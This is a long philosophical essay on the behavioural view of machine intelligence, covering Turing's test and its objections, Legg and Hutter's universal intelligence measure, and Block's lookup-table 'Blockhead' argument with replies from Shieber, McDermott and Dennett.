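A test that rewards deliberate mistakes seems unfair to machines, and Turing raised this objection himself. A man who pretended to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called the objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine plays the game well. He therefore treats passing the test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

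Turing also expected that people might not understand a machine that passed his test. He proposed writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside, but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. People would then have to judge the machine mostly by its behaviour.

Turing answered an argument close to the one Dreyfus made fifteen years later. According to this argument, people are not machines because nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation. For example, a driver who stops at red and goes at green needs another rule if a fault makes both lights come on together, and that rule may cause problems of its own. Turing agreed that nobody can write such a complete set of rules but denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct,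 which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, such as the fact that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People could lack complete rules of conduct and still obey complete laws of behaviour. Dreyfus later accepted the point about physical laws but thought it didn't help programmers.

Turing added that watching a system may not reveal the laws it follows. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. The example also gives supporters of the behavioural view a reason for caution, because they judge a system by everything it would do, and a test samples very little of that.

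### The argument from consciousness

In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Rather than argue about this, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game as a test rather than doubt that other people have minds.

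This reply leaves out a middle position. People can be confident that others are conscious without relying on behaviour alone, because other people have brains and bodies like their own.

Turing's better reply is an imaginary oral examination. A machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of emotion as "an easy contrivance". Turing thought this fairly described a machine that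 plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but not one that could keep up answers like these.

The examination is good evidence that a machine understands a poem, but much weaker evidence that it feels anything. A machine might explain why comparing someone to a winter's day is a poor compliment without ever enjoying a compliment itself. Turing thought there was some mystery about consciousness, but that nobody had to solve it before answering whether machines can think. The behavioural view is about thought and reason, so its supporters don't have to say that a machine that converses well also has feelings.

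Turing also noticed that critics who name something machines will never do are seldom impressed when someone describes how a machine could do it. The method has to be mechanical, so they think it "really rather base". He compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion. Each mental operation explained mechanically is another skin to strip off, and there may be nothing in the middle. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument. But if a mechanical explanation rules out thought, a complete science of the brain would show that people don't think.

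### Was Turing a behaviourist?

Behaviourists in philosophy hold that to describe a mind is really to describe behaviour, or dispositions to behave. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), Block reads Turing as defining intelligence in this behaviourist way, so that a thing is intelligent if and only if it can pass the Turing test. Turing was already famous for replacing the vague idea of mechanical calculation with an exact mathematical one, and Block thinks he hoped to do the same for intelligence. On this reading, Turing retreated to a weaker claim when he admitted that a thinking machine might fail the test.

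Jack Copeland denies that Turing was defining thinking. Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that he did not want to give a definition. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland also quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who thought Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

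The philosopher Diane Proudfoot offers another alternative to Block's reading. She thinks that for Turing intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, much as some philosophers think that to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light. In a 1948 report that supports her reading, Turing said that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Two people might therefore disagree about the same object because one had found out the rules of its behaviour. A behaviourist would find this odd, since the behaviour is the same for both observers. Turing's remark also helps explain why he hid the machine from the interrogator, and why he said in 1952 that the jury should not be experts on machines. But it describes when people are tempted to attribute intelligence, and leaves open whether they are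 right.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, builds on Proudfoot's reading to argue that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people think a machine has it. He compares the Turing test to a television cooking competition, where the winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the food. Relying on judges' opinions suits cooking better than it suits thought. If every judge dislikes blue cheese, there may be no further fact about whether the blue-cheese dish was the best, whereas if every teacher believes that a pupil can do long division but the pupil can't, the teachers are wrong.

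Turing's text fits Copeland's reading better than Block's on whether he meant to define thinking. In the paper's second section, before describing digital computers, he admits that a thinking machine might fail the test, so the admission is hard to see as a retreat. He also called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which would be strange to write after defining its main term. Still, his remark that nobody need worry if a machine passes exposes him to Block's main argument, which is against the claim that behaviour is sufficient.

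### Ryle, Dummett and Dennett

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the behavioural view a more general basis in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that an act is intelligent because of a hidden piece of thinking that comes before it. That thinking could itself be done well or stupidly, so it would need some earlier thinking to make it intelligent, and so on without end. Dreyfus's regress of rules closely resembles this argument. According to Ryle, people who ask whether a performance was intelligent are asking, in words that Block quotes, about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not about the performance's causes. Spectators can find out whether a marksman hit the bull's-eye by skill or luck without looking inside his head, by watching his next few shots and listening to the advice he gives other people.

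Ryle compared such capacities to brittleness. He held that to call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not that something inside it causes the breaking. That may be what the word means, but glass breaks easily because of its structure, which scientists can study. Similarly, Ryle may be right about how spectators judge the marksman, but it does not follow that the causes of the marksman's success could never change their verdict.

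Michael Dummett, another Oxford philosopher, applied a similar idea to language in 1976. Suppose a Martian learned a human language, or engineers built a robot that behaved in every way essential to a speaker. Dummett held that people would have as much right to credit either with implicit knowledge of what the language means as they have to credit a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. This claim is narrower than one about intelligence in general, but it would be hard to accept it and still deny that the robot could think at all.

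In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test by arguing that a short conversation can be good evidence of a very wide range of abilities. He illustrated this with a test for great cities, in which a city counts as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish for lunch. The fish dish doesn't make a city great, but a place that has everything on the list will almost certainly have thousands of other things too. The test works best if nobody has prepared for it, because a small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and one chef, and renting a Rembrandt.

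A conversation is harder to prepare for than Dennett's list because the judge can ask about anything, but the judge has to use that freedom. Rapaport reports that Dennett later distinguished friendly conversation from aggressive probing, and his defence of the test applies only to the probing. A judge who chats with a machine and never tries to catch it out has barely tested it, like a visitor who checks a city for a Rembrandt and nothing else on the list.

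### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block improved the behavioural view in stages before attacking it. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. The test cannot be wrong under this definition, so a machine counts as intelligent even if it passes by accident, and as unintelligent even if it fails for an irrelevant reason such as a sticking keyboard.

It is better to identify intelligence with a disposition to pass the Turing test, so that any one result is only evidence. But the verdict still depends on the judge. A good judge might spot an intelligent machine by its machine-like style, while a gullible one might be taken in by Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. ELIZA looked for words like "father" and replied with stock questions, such as what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. It seems wrong that whether a machine thinks should depend on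 how easily people are fooled. A behaviourist could require judges who are good at thinking about thinking, but would then be using the notion of thought to define intelligence, and even the best judges can make mistakes.

Block therefore removed the judge. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could specify in purely behavioural terms what makes a reply sensible. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, would then be a disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks that might be made to the machine, not only to the questions a judge happened to think of.

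Philosophers had developed several standard objections to behaviourism, mostly by thinking about desire and pain. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach observed that what people do depends on many mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will not take one if they think it is full of axle grease or that accepting it would oblige them to return the favour. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but never show it. Other actors could feel no pain but imitate it perfectly, and paralysed people can be in pain without showing it.

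A disposition to reply sensibly is not necessary for intelligence. An intelligent machine might play dumb because it believed this was in its interest, and a paralysed person might be unable to reply at all. But these cases do not show that the disposition is insufficient, which would require an example of a system that was disposed to reply sensibly to everything and yet was not intelligent.

Block's last improvement was to replace the disposition with a capacity, which a system can have even if it lacks the internal conditions for using it, such as a wish to reply or working muscles. The machine that plays dumb and the paralysed thinker both have this capacity without using it. The table shows how the objections affect each version.

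| Case | Passing a test | Disposition to reply sensibly | Capacity to reply sensibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect actor hides its intelligence | Counts against it | Counts against it | No objection |
| A thinker is paralysed | Counts against it | Counts against it | No objection |
| Other beliefs or desires stop a thinker from replying | Counts against it | Counts against it | No objection |
| Something unintelligent pretends to be intelligent | Counts against it, since it may fool the judge | No objection, if perfect pretence requires intelligence | No objection, if perfect pretence requires intelligence |

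Strict behaviourists might worry that mentioning internal conditions concedes too much to their opponents. Block allowed it because he thought even this version of behaviourism fails. A behaviourist could also describe the conditions without mentioning the mind, for example by specifying that a machine's fuses are intact or that a person has no curare, a paralysing poison, in the blood.

The conditions must be limited, however. Almost any modern computer could converse if somebody installed the right program, but it lacks the capacity to converse until then. Block made the same point about Jimmy Carter, who might have been able to bear children if surgeons had given him a womb, but did not therefore have the capacity to bear them. The behavioural view is most plausible as a claim about what a system can do as currently built and programmed.

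### Other people, Martians and pretenders

People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining one another's brains. Rapaport argues that a judge can assess a machine's intelligence the same way, from its output alone. Turing made an early form of this argument when he appealed to the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

But people bring a lot of background knowledge to their judgements of other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, for example, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that someone who sets an IQ test assumes the person taking it is not just a collection of special methods for answering common IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape, but not for a computer, because a programmer could build such a collection. The computer might then get a respectable score but be almost useless at everything else.

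The same answers can therefore be weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine. A supporter of the behavioural view can accept this and ask the machine a much wider range of questions. Parity is a good reason to count behaviour as evidence, and to stop demanding more of machines once they have done well on enough varied tests. It is a weaker reason to think that behaviour would prove intelligence whatever the mechanism. People who converse well all have broadly similar brains, so people have never had to choose between behaviour and mechanism when judging one another.

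The charge of chauvinism applies to those who would deny intelligence to anything that works in an unfamiliar way. Block himself described a case in which humans meet Martians, learn their language, trade with them, enjoy their films and write for their journals. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. Perhaps humans draw conclusions from English sentences by applying rules to the English directly, while Martians first translate the sentences into an artificial language in which the logic is easier to follow. It would be absurd to conclude from this difference that the Martians were not intelligent.

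The Martian example decisively refutes the view that intelligence requires human processing, but it does not show that every kind of processing would do. Block can accept everything the example shows, because he claims only that one particular way of producing sensible replies is not intelligent.

The argument from pretence is the best of the three. Someone who is not in pain can learn to wince and groan convincingly, but someone who is not intelligent cannot keep up a pretence of intelligence in an unrestricted conversation. Doing so requires working out what an intelligent person would say next, and anyone who can always do that is already intelligent. Similarly, a person who falsely claims to know Latin may get through a few sentences, but would have to know the language to discuss any subject in it for years.

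This explains why perfect actors are a much bigger problem for a behaviourist account of pain than for one of intelligence. But the argument is about pretenders, who have beliefs about what they are imitating and want to imitate it. It does not rule out something that gives sensible replies without having any beliefs or wishes. Block says his lookup machine is such a case, since it only retrieves stored replies. The behavioural view survives the standard objections, and its opponents need a case of this kind to refute it.

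### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned a behavioural account of intelligence into a mathematical measure. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarised their common theme as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Reasoning, planning and learning usually help with this, but Legg and Hutter do not require any particular mental abilities. They regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allow that abilities humans lack could also produce it.

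In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In a coin-guessing game, for example, the action is a guess, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is the money won. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

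- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to receive in environment μ.
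- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A simplified version with only two environments shows how the formula works. Each environment lasts four turns, and on each turn the agent presses one of two buttons, up or down. The steady environment gives a quarter of a point whenever the agent presses up. The alternating environment, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples, gives a quarter of a point whenever the agent presses a different button from the one before, so the first press scores nothing. Suppose the steady environment has a complexity of 2 bits and the alternating one 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/4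 and 1/8.

One agent reasons about which environment it is in. It presses up first. If it gets a reward, it concludes that it is in the steady environment and keeps pressing up. If it gets nothing, it concludes that it is in the alternating environment and switches buttons every turn. It earns 1 point in the steady environment and 3/4 of a point in the alternating one, so its score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 3/4, or 11/32.

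Another agent draws no conclusions. It always presses up first and then follows a stored table with two entries, "up, up, up" after a reward and "down, up, down" after no reward. It presses the same buttons as the agent that reasons, earns the same rewards and also scores 11/32.

The two scores have to be equal because the formula does not refer to what happens inside the agent. Legg and Hutter state that their definition puts no limits on an agent's internal workings, and they count any two mechanisms that follow the same rule π as the same agent. The measure therefore expresses the behavioural view clearly but is not an independent argument for it. Someone who thinks the agent with the table is not intelligent will conclude that the formula leaves something out.

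The measure captures the idea that intelligence is general. Deep Blue would score very low because it would earn almost no reward outside chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

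The weights reward agents for preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. He hands over the note if the player says yes and pockets it if the player says no. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will say yes every time. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player who missed the pattern might survive by saying no, but yes was still the intelligent choice. The formula gives the version with the gun less weight because it takes longer to describe. If the description needs ten extra bits, that version has about a thousandth of the weight of the simple one.

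*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents the measure as a conscientious attempt to define intelligence but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The choice of weights can make a large difference. In the toy example, an agent that always presses up scores 8/32, and one that starts with up and then alternates scores 7/32. If the two environments exchanged weights, the first agent would drop to 4/32 and the second would rise to 8/32. Complexity also depends on the computer chosen to run the descriptions. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference between reasonable choices is a small number of bits, but the simplest environments have the most weight, and a few bits there can change the ranking.

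Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because no program can work out the length of the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and distinguish their definition from a practical test, which could only sample some environments and estimate their complexity. The measure also doesn't settle whether a machine thinks. Even an agent that presses buttons at random scores above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever it does. A supporter of the behavioural view would need to add something to the formula to say which scores amount to having thought or reason.

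### What Dreyfus accepted

In 1972 Dreyfus accepted that AI could be judged by behaviour, and he took Turing's test as "a criterion for critics to use in evaluating their work". He referred readers to articles by Keith Gunderson and Michael Scriven for philosophers' doubts about the test. He didn't need to settle whether those doubts were justified, because he expected the programs to fail the test.

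Dreyfus set a modest standard for behaviour. A successful robot would only have to compete with people in the more "objective and disembodied" areas of life, well enough to win Turing's game. It would not have to choose a good wife or cross a busy street. This makes his argument about the body bolder than it may seem, because Turing's game is played in typed conversation, where nobody can see whether a machine has a body.

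Dreyfus also thought that an artificial nervous system would no doubt be intelligent if it was sufficiently like the human one and had sense organs and a body. A supporter of the behavioural view could agree, even though this sounds like a judgement based on mechanism. Dreyfus was saying only that a humanlike mechanism would be enough, and he expected such a machine to behave as people do.

Dreyfus predicted failures of behaviour, so a machine that conversed perfectly would count against his position. Block and Searle avoid this risk because they never denied that a machine could do so. Anthony Oettinger, the translation researcher, recognised the risk in his preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book, where he said that new evidence from AI itself might one day confirm or destroy Dreyfus's position. The fluency of language models is evidence of this kind.

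Dreyfus's defenders could still say that a fluent machine without a body or concerns does not really think. But the failed programs Dreyfus described would not support that claim, so his defenders would need an argument like Block's or Searle's.

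## Block's lookup machine

In 1981 Block described a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour on any subject but that he thought would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If he was right, the capacity to behave intelligently is not enough for intelligence, and the behavioural view is false. Philosophers often call the machine Blockhead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that people often present it as a decisive objection to Turing's test.

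Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956, before Block worked out the details and built an argument on them. In a passage quoted in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), they wrote that someone could in principle design a machine with a fixed response to every possible input. They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the usual meaning of the word. They suggested that a better definition would have to mention how the machine arrives at its responses.

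### How the machine works

Block's programmers prepare for a conversation that lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. The programmers pick out all those in which one party's replies are sensible. They can count a nonsensical reply as sensible if the interrogator has said "Let's see you talk nonsense". To make the replies consistent, they might ask themselves what a particular person would say, and Block suggested his Aunt Bertha. They then record all the selected conversations on tape.

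The string-searching version of the machine treats each conversation as a string of sentences. Suppose the interrogator types "Did you sleep well?" The machine finds every string that begins with this sentence. There are many, since Aunt Bertha might have slept well or badly, or might think the question rude. The machine picks one of these strings at random and types its second sentence, "No, the neighbour's dog barked all night." The interrogator asks, "What kind of dog is it?" The machine now finds the strings that begin with these three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth sentence, "A beagle." It produces each later reply in the same way, by searching for strings that begin with the whole conversation so far.

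To give that last reply, a person would have to remember the beagle and see that "the same" means "very silly". The machine only compared letters. The programmers had done that thinking, perhaps years earlier, when they imagined this conversation.

Block's tree-searching version needs less tape. The programmers write one reply to each sentence the interrogator might begin with. After each reply they list everything the interrogator might say next, write one reply to each, and so on. During the conversation, the machine follows the branch that matches what the interrogator types. In a toy language where the interrogator can say only three things at each turn, and each has two sensible replies, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible strings if both parties speak three times. The tree has only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 branches and stores 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 replies.

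McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, pointed out that the machine would also have to store timings. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge might notice if the machine answered both at the same speed.

Block thought that the same method could produce all of a person's behaviour, not only conversation. He imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for having such eyes. But a given number of dots can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so a Martian could see only finitely many things in an hour. Programmers could therefore list everything that might happen to such a creature and store a movement for each case. The result would be a robot that acted as sensibly as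 a person in every situation but worked entirely by lookup.

### The argument for psychologism

Block's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On the behavioural view, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator says is intelligent.
2. A lookup machine is possible in principle, and it would have this capacity.
3. A lookup machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore the behavioural view is false.
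5. An intelligent being could have exactly the same actual and potential behaviour as a lookup machine, and the two would then differ only in how they process information.
6. Therefore whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The conclusion in step 6 is psychologism. If the argument works against a capacity to reply sensibly, it also works against the cruder versions of the behavioural view. Step 5 requires that the machine could duplicate a real person, and Block admitted that he had not quite shown this. He suggested that the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

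Psychologism still allows Martians with unfamiliar minds to be intelligent, because it rules out only some ways of producing sensible replies. Similarly, a school can refuse to give marks for copied homework without requiring every pupil to use the same method.

Block said the lookup machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which he suggested might involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but he said little more about it. He did not think he needed a full account, since people could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if they had no better one. That is a fair answer if he is only rejecting a definition, but it gives little help in judging a machine that is neither a lookup table nor much like a person.

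The argument depends heavily on step 3, which Block expected readers to find obvious. One reason to accept it is that the machine's stored replies have no effect on one another. If Aunt Bertha learned that the dog was really a terrier, she would change what she said in countless possible conversations. The programmers would have to correct each affected reply in the machine separately. If they missed one, the machine would have no way to detect the inconsistency.

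### The size of the table

The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's test would take about 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings. The machine needs fewer than this, because the total includes conversations whose replies have nothing to do with the questions.

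The tree is much smaller because the machine has a single reply ready for each of the interrogator's sentences, so only those sentences multiply the branches. If the interrogator speaks 50 times, that makes (10^15)^50, or 10^750, branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one reply, there would be enough for five turns, which need about 10^75 replies. Six turns would need about 10^90, or the atoms of ten billion universes.

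Other estimates also suggest that the machine could not be built. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives 10^400 possible 100-word conversations using a 10,000-word vocabulary. McDermott let the interrogator type up to 500 characters per turn, using mostly common words, and estimated about 10^367 possible inputs each time. By that estimate, the replies to the interrogator's opening remark alone would not fit in the universe.

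Block hoped a cruder machine might be small enough to build. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, and the machine would not have to do better than ordinary people, who get bored, ramble and misread questions. But even if these measures reduced the interrogator's choices to a million sentences a turn, fifty turns would still need 10^300 branches, and 10^80 storage places would run out after thirteen turns.

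Block also suggested adding tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. McDermott objected that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Suppose the interrogator says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. A complete table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name. A program can save that space by storing the name and using it when asked, but then it is keeping track of a fact about the conversation. If enough improvements like this made the machine small enough to fit in a building, it might no longer be so obviously unintelligent. Block admitted that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

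### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block answered the objection that the machine would be too large to build mainly by arguing that it only has to be logically possible. He took the behavioural view to be a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a single conceivable exception would refute. He also argued that the view could not be a law of human psychology, because physics presumably rules out the machine, and people with the same psychology could live in a universe whose physics allowed it.

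According to McDermott, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot replied that the objection depends on reading Turing as defining thinking. If Turing claimed only that machines that do well in his game in fact think, a machine that could never exist is not a counterexample. This is a good defence of Turing, who probably was not offering a definition, but it does not help someone who holds that intelligence is the capacity to behave intelligently.

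Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, granted that Block was right in principle, but asked what a test could show about a machine small enough to fit inside the universe. He first considered how a sample of behaviour can be evidence of a general capacity. Suppose a judge tries k conversations at random and gets sensible replies in more than three quarters of them. If the machine could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance of a result this good would be less than e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

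A machine that relies on memory needs an entry for every conversation it can handle. Shieber estimated, very generously, that the universe could store 10^200 bits. English text carries about one bit of information per character, because each letter is partly predictable from the letters before it. A text of n characters therefore has about 2^n likely forms, and 2^n reaches 10^200 when n is about 665. That is a little over 130 words, which take about 40 seconds to say. Even if the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the table could cover only about four minutes of conversation.

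Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber answered that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

A table also has to be close enough to answer in time. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a larger store takes longer to reach, while adding very little to the length of conversation it can cover. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) takes this into account and puts the limit at about 27 seconds of conversation. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre could cover less than six seconds.

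Shieber concluded that the memorising machine is not a valid objection to the Turing test. His figures show that passing a long, unrestricted test is excellent evidence that a machine is not a lookup table, provided the judge chooses the questions freely. As Shieber noted in 2007, someone who keeps to subjects the programmers have prepared can produce a transcript that looks convincing but proves nothing. Block's argument is conceptual and never required the machine to exist, so the figures do not refute it.

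### Does the machine behave like a person?

The machine can talk only for as long as its programmers planned, so a critic might say that a proper test should have no fixed length. Block replied that people have limits too, since few could pass a test lasting ninety years and nobody could pass one lasting five hundred. The critic could answer that people, unlike a finite table, could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. Block accepted this, because the critic is now talking about memory, motivation and the mechanisms of language, which a behaviourist is not supposed to appeal to. He also imagined programmers who keep adding tape throughout the conversation without hearing the questions.

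A machine with old tapes could not discuss today's news. Block thought this would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The programmers could choose to imitate a clever Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He concluded that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He agreed with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

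Some differences in behaviour might support this. If a judge restarted the tree-searching machine and made the same remarks, it would give exactly the same replies, and McDermott noted that judges who compared notes might catch it this way. A machine that only types also cannot use words as people do when they point at things or follow instructions. But the programmers could deal with these differences by storing several replies to each remark, or by giving the machine a camera and a table of movements. To defend the behavioural view, Ben-Yami needs a difference that would remain however large the table became.

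### The chess player who copied moves

Defenders of the behavioural view may complain that Block is changing the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what happens inside, when people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block answered with a chess story, which he had heard was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. He waits for the grandmaster playing white to move, makes the same move on the other board, and copies the reply back, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Jones will either win one game and lose the other or draw both, an astonishing result for an amateur. People who find out how he did it will stop thinking that he is a genius, and they will not feel that they have changed the meaning of the word.

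The story shows that people already care about how someone produces a performance, but they may care because the trick would not work elsewhere. Jones would lose badly if he played one grandmaster alone, so learning his method changes what people expect him to do. In the terms used earlier, this is mechanism as evidence. The story therefore does not give Block the case he needs, in which the method matters even though it would never affect the results.

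Shieber pointed out that the same trick works against some computer security systems. An impostor can pass an identity check by forwarding each question to the person who holds the secret key and sending back that person's answers. A judge can prevent this in a Turing test by making sure the machine has no contact with anyone else.

Block also borrowed an idea from Hilary Putnam about natural kinds. Something can look like a typical member of a kind without belonging to it, as fool's gold looks like gold, and "intelligence" may be a word for such a kind. If so, one might ask what Block would say if people turned out to be lookup machines. He admitted that he might then have to call his machine intelligent. He compared the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" An atheist can agree that God would exist in that case and still be an atheist. Block thought that common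 sense and experimental psychology both gave overwhelming evidence against the idea that people work by lookup.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block compared the machine to a two-way radio. Someone who talks to an intelligent person over a radio hears sensible replies, but the radio does not think of them. Unlike the person on the radio, the programmers who wrote the lookup machine's replies never hear the questions, but they still deserve the credit for any clever pun it produces.

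Block denied that the intelligence of every programmed machine belongs to its programmers. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, it could work out things they had never thought of, and the intelligence would be its own. People's intelligence is likewise their own, even if they owe much of it to their parents' efforts.

The argument does not depend on the programmers, however. Block added in a note that a machine with the same tapes would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident. It is unintelligent because its processing is so simple.

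McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, challenged this by describing another way to make the table. He supposed that a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to have beliefs and hold a conversation. Since the judge has only an hour, the possible inputs are finite. For each possible opening remark, a programmer can work out in advance what the program would reply and replace that part of the program with an instruction to type the reply. The programmer then does the same for each possible second remark, and so on, until the program is a gigantic list of instructions like "if the judge has typed this, type that", which is equivalent to the lookup table. Software that makes programs run faster routinely makes changes of this kind, and none of them affects what the program would say. McDermott saw no point at which the program would stop being intelligent, so he concluded that nobody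 can simply assume that the table is unintelligent.

One objection to this argument is that a property can disappear gradually, or disappear from different parts of a program at different times. For example, a programmer could take a program that multiplies single digits by repeated addition, run it on all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9, and store the answers in a table. A new program that uses the table can retrieve 56 for 7 × 8 without adding anything, because the adding took place when the programmer made the table. Similarly, all the thinking behind the Aunt Bertha program's replies may have taken place while the programmer was working them out. This explains how the table could be unintelligent, but does not prove that it is.

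McDermott also argued that a table written by people should not count as a contestant. He imagined actors who prepare Aunt Bertha's reply to everything the judge might say next, then work two remarks ahead, then three, until they finish the whole table before the test begins. When they are only one remark ahead, the judge is clearly talking to the actors, and McDermott found no later point at which this stops being true. But a table that came about by accident could contain the same replies, so someone who disqualifies only the actors' table is relying on something other than behaviour, as Block says people should.

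### Dennett's amendment

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to exclude the lookup machine when he commented on an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. Newell and Simon had written that intelligence has to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". Search explodes when each extra step multiplies the work, as in Block's tree, where each extra turn multiplies the number of branches by 10^15. Dennett therefore suggested that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that averts such an explosion.

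Block answered that this concedes psychologism. Two machines could give exactly the same replies, one by a combinatorially explosive method and the other by an economical one, and Dennett would call only the economical one intelligent. Block seems right, although this is a very mild form of psychologism. It limits the resources a machine may use to produce its replies, but not how it produces them.

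Block also thought that "averts" was ambiguous. If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, people may not count as intelligent, because the brain may use exponential methods that work well enough on problems of ordinary size. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some version of the lookup machine might pass, though Shieber's figures make that very unlikely in a universe like ours. Finally, Block objected that Dennett had added the condition only to exclude one counterexample. He thought it would not exclude others, such as a machine that simulates a brain.

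Shieber replied that the condition is not arbitrary if it applies to storage, because a ban on exponential storage is a precise way to rule out memorisation. A judge can also check it without opening the machine, because a machine that fits inside a building is too small to store a lookup table for an hour of free questioning.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* includes economy in its measure. A table with m entries of b bits each has an "intelligence density" of log2(m)/(mb). With 1,024 entries of 10 bits, this is 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and doubling the number of entries roughly halves it. For the table of 100-word conversations, the density is effectively zero. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, gives the same score to any two agents that behave alike. Anyone who defines intelligence by this density accepts Block's claim that behaviour alone does not determine whether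 something is intelligent.

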